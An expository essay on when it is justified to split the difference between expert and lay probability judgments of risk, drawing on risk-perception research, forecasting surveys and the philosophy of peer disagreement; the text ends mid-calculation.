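# When Splitting the Difference Between Expert and Lay Risk Judgments Is Epistemically Justified

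## What does it mean to split the difference?

Experts and the public often give different probabilities for the same danger. Splitting the difference means adopting a probability somewhere between theirs. Philosophers have written about how a person should respond when others disagree, statisticians and psychologists about how to combine forecasts, and risk researchers about why lay and expert judgments of hazards diverge. All of this work bears on when such a compromise makes a belief more accurate.

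Suppose a food additive is on the market. A panel of toxicologists puts the chance that it causes serious harm at 1%, and a representative sample of the public puts it at 20%. A reader with no training in toxicology learns both numbers and has to form a view.

The direction of this gap is realistic for chemicals. *Intuitive Toxicology II* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues) compared 150 members of the Canadian Society of Toxicology with a representative sample of 1,506 Canadian adults. For 36 of 38 hazards, the public was more likely than the toxicologists to choose "high risk". Respondents picked from four verbal labels, so their answers do not translate into probabilities. Fewer than a third of the toxicologists who received the survey returned it.

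Experts are sometimes more worried than the public. In mid-2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reported forecasts of whether an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave a 62% chance and the general public 35%. Moving towards the public's figure would lower an expert's estimate.

### The possible responses

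The reader of the additive case could adopt the toxicologists' 1%. The reader would then give the public's 20% no weight in judging the additive's risk, though it might still matter for other purposes. To adopt the 20%, the reader would need a special reason to distrust the panel, such as proof that the manufacturer pays its members.

The midpoint is 10.5%. Philosophers who hold the equal weight view defend midpoints for disagreements between epistemic peers, people who seemed equally likely to be right before they disagreed. In an example from *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View*, two peers with credences of .8 and .2 should both move to .5. Toxicologists and the public do not seem to be peers on toxicology, so 10.5% would need some further argument.

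Weighted values fill the rest of the scale. A weight is the share of influence that one number has on the result, and the weights add up to 1. If *w* is the weight on the toxicologists, the reader ends at

*w* × 1% + (1 − *w*) × 20%.

Setting *w* to 1 gives the toxicologists' number, 0 gives the public's, and 0.5 gives the midpoint. At *w* = 0.9, the public's number gets only 10% of the weight, but the result is 2.9%, nearly three times the toxicologists' number.

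Finally, the reader could report a range, from 1% to 20%, instead of a single number. Elkin and Wheeler, in *Resolving Peer Disagreements Through Imprecise Probabilities*, set two requirements for any response to a disagreement between peers. It should stay within the range of the peers' views, and it should be able to preserve their agreement about which facts are irrelevant. Averaging can fail the second requirement. Suppose both groups agree that the manufacturer's nationality has no bearing on harm, but the toxicologists think it 20% likely that the manufacturer is foreign and the public thinks it 80% likely. A reader who averages all of their probabilities, including the joint probability of harm and a foreign manufacturer, starts at 10.5% for harm. On learning that the manufacturer is foreign, this reader must raise that to 16.2% because the public's opinions now get more weight, even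 though neither group would change its own estimate.

A range avoids that oddity, but "between 1% and 20%" doesn't much help someone decide whether to buy the product. The range is also the same whether the panel has five toxicologists or five hundred.

### Credences and the people who hold them

A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of a person who is 80% confident in a claim and so has a credence of 0.8 in it. On a simple account of how credences relate to action, someone with a credence of 0.01 that the additive is harmful should be willing to pay up to $1 for a bet that pays $100 if it is, and someone with a credence of 0.2 should be willing to pay up to $20. The same entry notes that this link is loose, since a person who hates the anxiety of gambling may reasonably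 refuse a good bet.

"Expert" is harder to define. Grundmann argues in *Experts* that an expert in a domain has more evidence about it than most people do at the time, reasons from that evidence more reliably, and meets an absolute standard of competence. The last condition excludes the phrenologist Franz Gall, who knew more than his contemporaries about a method that could never have worked. The definition doesn't include reputation, because charlatans can have a good one and geniuses can go unrecognised.

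Survey researchers can rarely test people for all this, so they recruit by training, publications or occupation. From here on, "expert" means someone with specialist training or research in the field that the risk belongs to. This definition is a fair proxy for Grundmann's conditions in toxicology, but a weaker one where the field is new or its borders are unclear. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that many were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the core concepts of AI safety. Their skill at building AI systems does not by itself make them experts on whether those systems could cause a catastrophe.

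A layperson has neither specialist knowledge of the risk nor a measured forecasting record. Superforecasters are not laypeople under this definition because they are generalists whom researchers select for high measured accuracy on past short-term questions. The name comes from a forecasting tournament whose organisers, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*, put the top 2% of first-year performers together in elite teams. A superforecaster might know no more about food additives than the reader does, but has a record of turning scattered information into good probabilities. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the founding report of the survey series behind the 2026 forecasts on AI harm, lists superforecasters separately from both experts and the general public. Their forecasts can fall outside the range between those two groups. On the question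 about an AI-driven harm event, the median superforecaster gave 70%, above the experts' 62%.

### What a group's number summarises

The invented panel's figure of 1% is a summary of many answers, and no toxicologist on the panel need believe that the risk is exactly 1%. Such a summary is usually a mean (the sum divided by the number of people) or a median (the middle answer when all are in order), and the two can differ a great deal. If nine toxicologists answer 1% and a tenth answers 40%, the panel's median is 1% and its mean is 4.9%. Using the mean instead of the median would make "the experts' number" almost five times as large, even before the public's estimates are considered.

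The median and mean of experts' estimates can differ widely in real surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave probabilities that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. On one wording of the question, which 1,321 of them answered, the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) notes. Depending on the wording, 41.2% to 51.4% of respondents gave more than 10%. Someone who wants to meet the experts halfway must first choose whether to use the median or the mean.

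How a sample is selected matters as much as how its answers are summarized. For the 2026 paper's own survey, the audience of a public event on AI risk at Harvard University answered a nearly identical question before the event began, and the median answer fell in the 40% to 60% band. The paper attributes the gap from the researchers' 5% partly to self-selection, since people who attend such an event are likely to be worried already, and partly to differences in wording, answer format and date. This is why the additive case uses a representative sample of the public. A figure of 20% from the readers of one campaign's newsletter would not be equivalent to 20% from that sample.

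A single figure can also hide a split among the experts. In *Intuitive toxicology*, the first American study of this kind, Neil, Malmfors and Slovic (1992) found toxicologists sharply divided over whether animal studies can predict a chemical's effect on human health. In the later Canadian survey, Slovic and colleagues showed toxicologists a summary of four studies of one chemical, in male and female rats and mice, and asked how strong the evidence of cancer was in each. Only eight respondents (5.7%) agreed on all four with the majority of an official US panel that had already rated the same studies. Asked whether a second chemical was acceptable in rubber teats for baby bottles, 24.6% said yes, 48.7% said no and the rest had no opinion.

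Some of this disagreement was related to where the toxicologists worked, which has little to do with the data. Among those in industry, 42.1% agreed that evidence of cancer in animals makes it reasonably sure that a chemical will cause cancer in humans, compared with 58.3% in universities and 56.4% in government. The researchers warn against reading this as simple bias, because the groups were small and differed in the work they did. Still, a panel drawn mostly from one type of employer could give a noticeably different figure from a panel drawn from another. Toxicologists seem aware of the problem, as 53.3% disagreed that experts can accurately estimate the health risks from chemicals in the environment.

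### Accuracy, fairness and caution

People recommend compromise for very different reasons, which are easy to confuse, and a number that suits one purpose may not suit another. In *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, Pettigrew (2017) imagines two influenza experts whose credences in a pandemic in a certain year are 0.5 and 0.2. He notes that one might want a combined number to set one's own credence, to publish as the profession's collective view, or to inform a decision about research funding.

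Accuracy is the reason that matters for the reader's own credence. On a common account, a credence is an estimate of a claim's truth value, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The closer the credence is to that value, the more accurate it is. The public's 20% is closer if the additive is harmful, and the toxicologists' 1% is closer if it is harmless. In a single case, then, the midpoint is always the second most accurate of the three.

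The argument for splitting the difference has to be about the long run. Suppose toxicologists give each of many additives a 1% chance of being harmful, the public gives each a 20% chance, and we score each credence by its average squared distance from the truth value. The midpoint then beats both groups' figures if between 5.75% and 15.25% of the additives are harmful. If fewer are, the reader does best with the experts' figure, and if more are, with the public's. Since the reader does not know the true share, any argument from accuracy must give grounds for expecting it to fall within that range.

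The "wisdom of crowds" does not by itself justify splitting the difference. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, follow earlier work in defining the phrase as the tendency of an average estimate to outperform the average individual forecaster. The reader needs to know whether a mixture of toxicologists and laypeople outperforms the toxicologists alone, which is a harder test.

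Fairness, or democratic legitimacy, is a different kind of reason. The people who eat the additive bear the risk, and on most views of democracy they should have a say in whether to take that risk. Many experts accept this. In the Canadian survey, only 31.3% of toxicologists agreed that decisions about health risks should be left to the experts, and only about a third agreed that society may impose a very small risk on people without their consent. A government can respect these claims with a public consultation, a label on the packet or a vote. None of these requires anyone to believe that the chance of harm is 10.5%, a figure that perhaps no toxicologist or member of the public accepts.

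The third reason is caution about the worst case, and it is the one most easily mistaken for a reason to change the risk estimate. Suppose a regulator accepts the toxicologists' estimate of a 1% chance that the additive is harmful. A ban would cost $50 million, and the additive would do $10 billion of damage if it is harmful. The expected damage is 1% of $10 billion, or $100 million, which is twice the cost of the ban. On these figures, the regulator should ban the additive at any credence above 0.5%, so it doesn't need to raise its estimate to 10% to justify the ban.

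Pretending would also distort the regulator's priorities. If the honest estimate for a second additive, with the same stakes, is 5%, it deserves attention before the first. A regulator who has raised the first additive's probability to 10% out of caution will wrongly put the first one ahead. The calculation already includes the size of the possible damage, so raising the probability to reflect it counts the damage twice.

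A US ban on a food dye separates action from belief more starkly. In January 2025 the US food and drug regulator, the FDA (2025), announced that it was revoking its authorisation of the dye Red No. 3 in food and ingested drugs. Two studies had found cancer in male rats at high doses, through a hormonal mechanism that does not occur in humans. The agency stated in the same notice that the available science did not support claims of a risk to people. It acted because a 1960 law, the Delaney Clause, forbids it to authorise any colour additive found to cause cancer in humans or animals. Unlike the invented regulator, the FDA was not weighing a small probability against a large loss, because the law gave it no discretion. It would therefore be a mistake to infer from the ban that the agency thought the dye dangerous to people.

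### What an argument from accuracy has to settle

Neither fairness nor caution, then, gives the reader a reason to move from 1% towards 20%. A reason from accuracy depends on facts about the two groups and their numbers:

- Whether both groups answered the same question. The toxicologists may have taken "serious harm" to mean a measurable rise in deaths, and the public may have taken it to mean any lasting illness in a child.
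- Whether the public has evidence that the toxicologists lack. If the 20% comes from news reports of a study that the panel has already read, the reader who averages will count that study twice.
- Whether the two groups are close enough in reliability for both to earn a substantial weight.
- Whether their errors tend to run in different directions, so that some of the error cancels. If both groups overrate the danger of synthetic chemicals, everything between their numbers is too high as well.
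- Which averaging rule is sound. The arithmetic midpoint of 1% and 20% is 10.5%, while the geometric mean of the odds, another way of giving both sides equal weight, comes to about 4.8%.

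## Are experts and laypeople estimating the same thing?

The toxicologists' 1% and the public's 20% are worth averaging only if both are probabilities of the same event. Psychologists have doubted since the late 1970s that the two groups mean the same thing by "risk". Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein started a line of work now called the psychometric paradigm, in which respondents rate many hazards on numerical scales and researchers look for statistical patterns in the ratings.

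### What the ratings measured

*Rating the Risks* (1979) reports how four groups rated the risk of death from 30 activities and technologies, such as nuclear power, handguns and swimming. Three of the groups were lay people from Eugene: 40 members of the League of Women Voters (a civic organisation), 30 college students, and 25 members of a business and professional club. The fourth was 15 people from around the country who worked in risk assessment, including an economist, a lawyer and a biochemist. Respondents gave the least risky item a 10 and scaled the others from there, so a rating of 200 meant twenty times as risky as that item.

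League members and students ranked nuclear power first for risk, and the club members ranked it eighth. The experts thought it was much less risky than any lay group did, but they rated X-rays, surgery and swimming as riskier than the lay groups did.

The researchers found technical estimates of annual deaths for 25 of the 30 items and compared them with the ratings. The correlation was .92 for the experts, .62 for the League members, .56 for the club members and .50 for the students. Squaring these correlations shows that annual deaths account for 85% of the variation in the experts' ratings and between 25% and 38% in the lay groups' ratings. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein concluded that the experts had treated "risk" as another word for annual deaths.

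Fifteen people is a very small sample. A lawyer who works in risk assessment is not an expert on pesticides or surgery in the sense used here, and the .92 correlation may partly reflect the participants' familiarity with mortality tables.

The lay groups' ratings probably didn't differ from the experts' only because lay people were also trying to rate deaths and didn't know the numbers. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) summarises another set of studies, in which students and League members learned that about 50,000 Americans die in motor vehicle accidents each year and then estimated the toll from 40 other causes. They mostly knew which causes killed the most people and which the fewest, but they got the amounts wrong. They overestimated rare and dramatic causes such as tornadoes and botulism, and they thought accidents killed as many people as disease, which killed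 about 15 times as many.

So lay people could rank causes of death fairly well, but they took other things into account when judging risk. The League members and students in *Rating the Risks* also estimated annual deaths for the 30 items. They gave nuclear power the highest risk rating on the list but the lowest death estimate for an average year.

One of those other things was the possibility of a disaster. Respondents estimated how many times more people would die in a disastrous year than in an average one. For nuclear power, almost 40% of the answers implied more than 10,000 deaths, and more than a quarter implied 100,000 or more. The US government's Reactor Safety Study had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about 2,000,000 to 1 against it in a given year.

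The rest had to do with the character of the hazard. All four groups rated the 30 items on nine qualities, including whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it, how familiar it is and how much they dread it. They put nuclear power at or near the bad end of nearly every scale. Ratings of dread and lethality, combined with respondents' own estimates of deaths in normal and disastrous years, predicted the risk ratings of League members and students with a multiple correlation of .95. None of the nine qualities predicted the experts' risk ratings.

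Because many of these qualities go together (a voluntary risk usually seems controllable, for example), the researchers used factor analysis, a method that reduces many correlated scales to a few underlying ones, and found that two factors were enough. In later work with more hazards and scales, which Slovic reviewed in *Perception of Risk* (1987), these became known as "dread risk" and "unknown risk". Dread risk combines lack of control, catastrophic potential, fatal consequences and an unfair spread of risks and benefits. Unknown risk describes hazards that are new, unobservable, delayed in their effects and poorly understood by science. The higher a hazard scored on dread, the riskier lay people thought it and the more they wanted the government to regulate it.

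A lay rating of "high risk" therefore combines a belief about facts, such as how many people a meltdown would kill, with a view about what makes a death worse. Evidence could show the belief to be wrong, but mortality figures can't refute the view. Averaging such a rating with an expert's estimate of deaths gives a result with no clear meaning. A guide to risk controversies from the National Academies, the scientific bodies that advise the US government, discusses the problem under two headings, one on how laypeople and experts speak different languages and the other on how they are solving different problems.

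### Values, mistakes or culture

Slovic has argued that laypeople's concept of risk includes more than experts' does, and that much of what it adds is legitimate. People can rationally mind an involuntary risk more than a chosen one, or a single accident with 10,000 victims more than 10,000 accidents with one victim each. On this view, an official who corrects the public's risk ratings to match death statistics is overriding people's values while claiming to educate them.

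The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks this is too generous. In *Probability Neglect* (2002), he argued that when a bad outcome stirs strong emotion, people attend to the outcome and largely ignore how likely it is. One of his main pieces of evidence is an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, in which participants said how much they would pay to avoid a chance of a painful electric shock. The median was $7 when the chance was 1% and $10 when it was 99%, so a 99-fold increase in probability raised the amount by less than half. For a loss of $20 in cash, which is less vivid, the same change in probability raised the median from $1 to $18. The pattern for shocks is hard to justify by appeal to any value.

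Evidence can sometimes show whether a lay risk judgment reflects a factual mistake or a value. If someone's alarm about nuclear power fades when they learn the likely death toll, the alarm rested on a mistake. If it persists, and they object to having had no choice about living near the plant, it looks more like a value. Surveys rarely ask why people remain alarmed, so most published ratings don't show how much is due to mistakes and how much to values.

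Dan Kahan, another legal scholar, rejects what he sees as Sunstein's picture of calm experts and emotional laypeople. *Fear of Democracy* (2006), which he wrote with Slovic and others, argues that people judge dangers in ways that fit their cultural outlook. People who prize individual enterprise tend to doubt environmental risks, because accepting them would invite restrictions on commerce, while egalitarians tend to find the same risks credible. In a 2012 study of 1,540 American adults, Kahan and colleagues found that these cultural groups were furthest apart on climate change among people with the best scores in science and numeracy, which suggests that ignorance alone doesn't explain the disagreement.

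It is less clear that culture affects experts on their own subject. Kahan and colleagues tested this in 2016 with 253 sitting judges and 800 members of the public. The judges were as culturally divided as the public about climate change and marijuana. When both groups interpreted ambiguous statutes, culture affected the public's answers but not the judges'. Professional training seems to have prevented cultural influence only within the judges' own field. The same may be true of toxicologists, although the differences between industry and university toxicologists in the Canadian survey suggest that training doesn't prevent it completely.

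Slovic, Sunstein and Kahan disagree sharply about how governments should treat public fear, but their disagreement matters less to someone who wants an accurate credence. If Slovic is right, a lay rating partly expresses values, which are not evidence about how often something happens. If Sunstein is right, the rating hardly depends on probability at all. If Kahan is right, it depends partly on who was in the sample. None of the three gives a reason to treat the rating as a probability and average it with the experts' estimate.

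### Values in the experts' numbers

Experts' estimates also depend on value judgments. The philosopher Richard Rudner made the classic argument for this in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist must decide whether it is strong enough to accept the hypothesis, and how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner thought we should demand much more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting a hypothesis inductive risk.

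Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and let others decide what to do. For the additive, the toxicologists would report 1% and a regulator would choose the threshold for a ban. This division of labour is attractive, and anyone who splits the difference roughly assumes that the numbers being combined were produced this way.

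Heather Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) discusses a study of rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product. Over twelve years, three sets of pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver and counted different numbers of tumours. Some slides were borderline, and dioxin looks more dangerous if pathologists call those cases malignant than if they call them benign. Either choice risks an error with consequences for people, and the choice shapes the data before anyone calculates a probability.

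Official risk assessment contains many such choices. The philosopher Shrader-Frechette (1995) notes in *Evaluating the Expertise of Experts* that the US government's standard guide spends five pages listing "inference options", such as how to extrapolate from a small population to a large one. According to the guide, policy considerations affect some of these choices. Her most striking example is the 1992 evaluation of Yucca Mountain in Nevada as a site for nuclear waste. The Department of Energy told its scientists to find the site either suitable or unsuitable, with no option to call the evidence insufficient. It also told them to count a failure to prove the site unsuitable as proof that it was suitable. Shrader-Frechette wants the public to help set such defaults, but not to make the scientific judgments.

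In the additive case, the toxicologists' 1% might be their actual credence, or it might come from an official method that deliberately overstates risk to be safe. If they used such a method, their actual credence is below 1%, and moving up towards the public's 20% would add a second margin of caution.

An expert's number can also be too low because it answers a narrower question than the reader's. According to Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, a calculated probability is really the probability of the event given that the argument behind the calculation is sound. If *X* is the event and *A* means that the argument is sound, the probability the reader wants is

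P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*).

The Reactor Safety Study put the chance of the accident at 1 in 2,000,000. Suppose, for illustration, that there is 1 chance in 1,000 that the analysis contains a serious flaw, and that if it does, the chance of the accident is 1 in 1,000. The possibility of a flaw then adds about 1 in a million, which brings the total to about 1 in 670,000, three times the published figure. In 1976 the physicist John Holdren, quoted in *Facts vs. Fears*, argued that reactors were so complicated that the chance of a serious error in the safety analysis made the tiny calculated probabilities meaningless. A distrustful layperson who thinks "they've probably missed something" may be responding to this chance of error. The sensible remedy is to ask the experts for an all-things-considered probability that includes the chance of their own error,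 rather than to average in the lay figure, which would be a crude substitute.

### How the response format changes the answer

People's answers may be unstable even when a question asks plainly for a probability. The clearest evidence comes from a tournament on existential risk, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. From June to October 2022, specialists and superforecasters estimated the chances of various global catastrophes. The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, who answered in percentages. Their median estimate was 5% for human extinction by 2100, close to the specialists' 6%, and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

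The institute then asked respondents from the same sample the questions in a different format. It showed them ten examples of events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), then asked them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median estimate was 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI. These were lower than the earlier estimates of 5% and 2% by factors of 750,000 and 600,000.

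This would undermine splitting the difference with the specialists. The midpoint between specialists and graduates is 5.5% with the percentage answers but 3% with the 1-in-X answers, because the graduates' number becomes practically zero. The geometric mean of the odds falls even further, from about 5.5% to about 0.007% (1 in 15,000). The graduates presumably learned little about human extinction between the two surveys, so new information is unlikely to explain the drop.

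We can't tell what caused the drop, because the institute changed the response format and added the examples at the same time. Older experiments that varied them separately show that either can shift answers. In one that Slovic and colleagues report, Fischhoff and Donald MacGregor asked some participants how many people die for every 100,000 who catch influenza, and the mean answer was 393. They told others that 80 million people catch it in a normal year and asked how many die. The mean answer was 4,800, or 6 per 100,000, more than 60 times lower. Examples can also shift estimates, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In the causes-of-death research, most estimates were lower, some by a factor of five, when participants started from the 1,000 annual deaths by electrocution instead of the 50,000 on the roads.

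Multiplying the two effects gives a factor of about 300, far short of 600,000. But people have some experience of influenza and none of human extinction, so their views on extinction were probably much weaker and easier for the wording to change. The percentage scale may have contributed too. Someone who thinks extinction is "possible but very unlikely" will naturally write 1% or 2%, since anything smaller needs a decimal point, whereas they can make X as large as they like.

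*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally see "1 in 20" as riskier than the equivalent "5%". This may be compatible with the institute's result, even though the 1-in-X format produced the lower estimates there. If people choose a number to match a feeling of slight danger, and "1 in 20" feels too alarming, they will pick a larger X. To test this, researchers would need to randomly assign people to four groups, which would give estimates as percentages or as 1-in-X, with or without the rare examples.

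Nobody seems to have run the same comparison on experts, so we can't assume that their estimates would stay the same when the form of the question changed. AI researchers' estimates do depend on it. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) asked some researchers for the year by which an event would have a certain probability, and others for the probability that it would happen by a certain year. The two forms are logically equivalent, but the answers differed on every prediction question, and the paper averaged over them. That survey was about timing, so its effects may not carry over to tiny probabilities. Experts who have thought about extinction for years should also be less affected by the form of a question than members of the public, and superforecasters have had a lot of practice with probabilities. But even a smaller effect could matter a great deal, since a drop of only a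 thousandfold would turn an expert's 3% into 0.003%.

Some participants in the main tournament also had trouble with very small probabilities. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the tournament's data, reports that 5 of 157 forecasters gave extinction a probability of exactly 0, and 7 of 163 did so for extinction from AI. They were probably rounding, since a credence of 0, taken literally, means that no evidence could ever change the person's mind.

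Researchers knew before the tournament that the choice of method might matter, and *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) discussed how to choose tools for eliciting probabilities. After the tournament, the institute listed better methods for low probabilities among its research aims in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*. One reply, *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts*, suggested having people first choose an order of magnitude, say between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then narrow it down. It also suggested giving less weight to forecasters who handle small probabilities badly. These are reasonable ideas, but it remains unsettled which method best captures what people believe, or whether most people have definite beliefs about such events.

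### Which numbers are fit to average

Two estimates should be averaged only if they pass two checks. They should concern the same event, population and period, and each should stay roughly the same when the same people answer in a different format. Even a fairly large shift can be acceptable. If the public's figure for the additive moves from 20% to 15% when people say how many of 1,000 such additives would be harmful, it is still far from the toxicologists' 1%, and the disagreement is real. If it moves to 1 in 100,000, it is now below the toxicologists' figure, and there is no lay credence to average. The graduates' 5% for human extinction fails this second check. Experts' estimates have to pass it too, and their extinction estimates have not yet been tested this way.

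Differences in values, such as caution about the worst case, should affect the decision. Suppose one technology kills 100 people every year, and another has a 1% chance each year of an accident that kills 10,000. Both have an expected death toll of 100 a year. A public that dreads disasters may want much more spent on preventing the second, and a government can respect that by giving deaths in a disaster more weight than other deaths, without changing the 1% estimate.

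## Does the philosophy of disagreement support equal weight?

Suppose the toxicologists and the public do mean the same thing by "serious harm", and both would keep their estimates of 1% and 20% if someone reworded the question. Then they really disagree, and the reader has to decide how much weight to give each estimate. Philosophers have studied this problem mostly through small cases in which two people consider the same question and reach opposite conclusions. The equal weight view, on which epistemic peers should move to the midpoint, comes from that debate. Its best-known version also covers people who are not equally likely to be right.

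### A rule for peers, superiors and inferiors

In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) imagines two friends who judge a horse race and regard each other as equally good judges. One becomes confident that Horse A won, and the other becomes just as confident that Horse B did. Elga thinks each should now give their own verdict a 50% chance of being right.

Suppose instead that one of the friends could reasonably stay 70% confident. Over a long series of races, with no outside information about who won, this friend could attribute about 70% of the mistakes in their disagreements to the other person and become almost certain of being the better judge. The only evidence would be that they had disagreed. Elga finds this absurd even if the friend really is the better judge, because nobody can tell which set of verdicts is correct just by comparing them. Philosophers call this reasoning bootstrapping.

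The exact rule is more general than the example. Once an advisor turns out to disagree with you, you should be as confident in your answer as you would have been beforehand if you had only imagined such a disagreement:

P(I am right) = P₀(I would be right | we disagree, in these circumstances).

P₀ is the prior probability, which you would assign if you set aside both your own reasoning about the disputed question and the advisor's opinion. The circumstances are whatever you have learned about how the disagreement arose. If you expected your friend to be wrong in 80% of your disagreements in hot weather, and the day is hot, you should be 80% confident that your friend is wrong. The circumstances can include how absurd the other answer looks. If you calculate your share of a modest dinner as $28 and your friend says $280, you can favour your own answer, because you would have expected in advance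 to be right in a disagreement like that.

Under the equal weight view, if you would have expected an advisor to be right in 90% of your disagreements, you should be 90% confident that the advisor is right when one occurs. The figure is one half only for epistemic peers, whom Elga defines as people equally likely to be mistaken if they disagree. Elga warns that, despite its name, the view "does not in general call for simply averaging" two people's probabilities. Simpson points out in *Epistemic peerhood and the epistemology of disagreement* that a doctor who accepts a view of this kind need not retract a diagnosis because the patient disagrees.

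Other philosophers define peers differently. According to Simpson, Gary Gutting introduced the term for people equal in virtues such as intelligence, honesty and thoroughness, and later writers added equal familiarity with the evidence. The definition matters for risk judgments because a bright and conscientious layperson could match a toxicologist in all of Gutting's virtues and still be far more likely to be wrong about an additive. For someone who wants an accurate credence, the relevant measure is the likelihood of error.

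Even two peers shouldn't always settle on the midpoint. In *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, Christensen describes a person who arrives at a credence of .92, after lowering it slightly to allow for mistakes, and then learns that a peer reached .91 in a similar way. Averaging would lower the person's credence to .915, but the peer's answer is a sign that neither of them made a mistake, so the person should become more confident than .92. This counts against arithmetic averaging as a general formula, and the method has other formal problems too.

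### Does the original evidence still count?

Elga's rule requires people to rate an advisor without using the reasoning in dispute. Christensen makes this a separate principle, Independence, under which you shouldn't rely on the reasoning behind your original belief about a claim when deciding how far someone else's opinion on it should change yours. In his standard case, two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic split a restaurant bill, and one gets $43 and the other $45. The friend who got $43 can't say "the answer is $43, so my friend must have slipped", because that would beg the question. Christensen notes that a non-expert could use the same reasoning to dismiss a whole field of experts.

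Under Independence, a campaigner can't discount the toxicologists by arguing that the additive is harmful, and a toxicologist can't discount the public by arguing that it is safe. Both can appeal to who has read the studies, who paid for them, and how earlier verdicts turned out.

Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, thinks the equal weight view leaves out something essential, which is what the peers' evidence supports. Suppose two peers study the same evidence and reach credences of .8 and .2. On the equal weight view, both should move to .5. But if the evidence really supports .2, and the second peer saw this while the first misread it, Kelly finds it implausible that they should make equally large revisions. In his second case, both peers misread the evidence, reaching .7 and .9 when it supports .3. On the equal weight view, they should settle on .8, and it would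 be unreasonable for them to be any less confident than that.

His alternative is the total evidence view, on which a reasonable credence depends on both the original evidence and what peers make of it. For example, a mathematician who has found a valid proof should still lose some confidence when one colleague after another independently rejects it. How much peers' opinions matter depends on how many there are, how independent they are, and how strong the original evidence is.

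Kelly also has an answer to the bootstrapping argument. He doesn't recommend being 70% confident that you are right in every dispute, since in some of them the evidence will favour the friend. He does accept that you could reasonably stop regarding someone as a peer after many disagreements, provided that you really had judged the evidence better each time. This is his main disagreement with Elga, who thinks that being right gives you no advantage without an independent sign of it. Kelly admits that seeing through a bad argument can feel just like dogmatically missing a good one.

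Christensen replies that conciliation, which means moving substantially towards a peer's view, is the right response to only one piece of evidence, the peer's opinion. The person who misread the studies still has to correct that mistake, so their .5 isn't fully rational. This seems to me a good defence of the principle, but it concedes a lot to anyone interested in accuracy, because two people can compromise exactly as they should and still end up far from the truth.

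The debate remains open. Lord wrote what he called an obituary for conciliation in *From Independence to Conciliationism*, and Jonathan Dixon declared in 2024 that there was "no hope" for it. Justin (2025) defends it in *More Hope for Conciliationism* by separating claims about peers from the broader claim that evidence of your own unreliability should change what you believe. The broader claim also covers a pilot who may be short of oxygen. Her fuel calculation seems clear to her, but pilots in that state get such calculations right only half the time. Some philosophers deny that this should change her belief about the fuel, and they will reject conciliation for the same reason. Justin doesn't settle whether they are right, but he argues that if such evidence should change our beliefs, conciliation between peers probably follows.

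Much of the criticism concerns Independence. If a colleague who normally knows as much history as you do says the Black Death never happened, you seem entitled to dismiss him because you have overwhelming evidence that it did. Lord objects that Independence rules out this good reason. Justin narrows the principle so that you need to set aside only the reasoning that the disagreement calls into question. You and the colleague are peers in common historical knowledge, so you may still rely on a specialised article you have read. He concedes that this may give the wrong answer if the colleague has read the same article.

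Moon offers further counterexamples in *Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement* (2016), and they have a parallel in risk disputes. Suppose a trustworthy regulator tells a reader that an additive is safe and that a certain laboratory's tests are worthless. If the laboratory then reports harm, the reader can surely discount that report, even though the reason for doing so came in the same message as the disputed belief.

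Dixon objects that conciliation undermines itself. Philosophers who regard each other as peers disagree about it, so those who accept it should suspend judgment on whether it is true. Justin replies that if belief comes in degrees, someone who averages the views of peers who mostly favour conciliation could still be fairly confident of it. But his own long list of critics makes it far from certain that most peers do favour it.

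Both camps reserve equal weight for peers, and neither offers a reason to give it to people who differ greatly in reliability. For disagreements between experts and the public, this agreement matters more than the camps' disputes.

### Two groups and a yes-or-no hazard

Elga's rule can be applied numerically if we know how reliable each group is. Suppose a reader starts with a 50% credence that an additive is harmful. Experts then call it safe, and the public calls it harmful. The experts' verdicts are right 90% of the time and the public's majority verdicts 60% of the time, whether an additive is harmful or safe. The two groups' errors are independent, so a mistake by the experts makes a mistake by the public no more or less likely.

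In a hypothetical set of 100 such additives, 50 are harmful. The experts call 5 of the harmful ones safe, and the public objects to 3 of those. The experts also call 45 of the harmless ones safe, and the public objects to 18 of those. The public therefore objects to 21 additives that the experts call safe, and 3 of the 21, or about 14%, are harmful. If the reader had only the experts' judgment, the figure would be 5 in 50, or 10%.

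The same calculation is shorter in odds, the probability of harm divided by the probability of safety. The reader starts at 1 to 1 and multiplies by the strength of each verdict:

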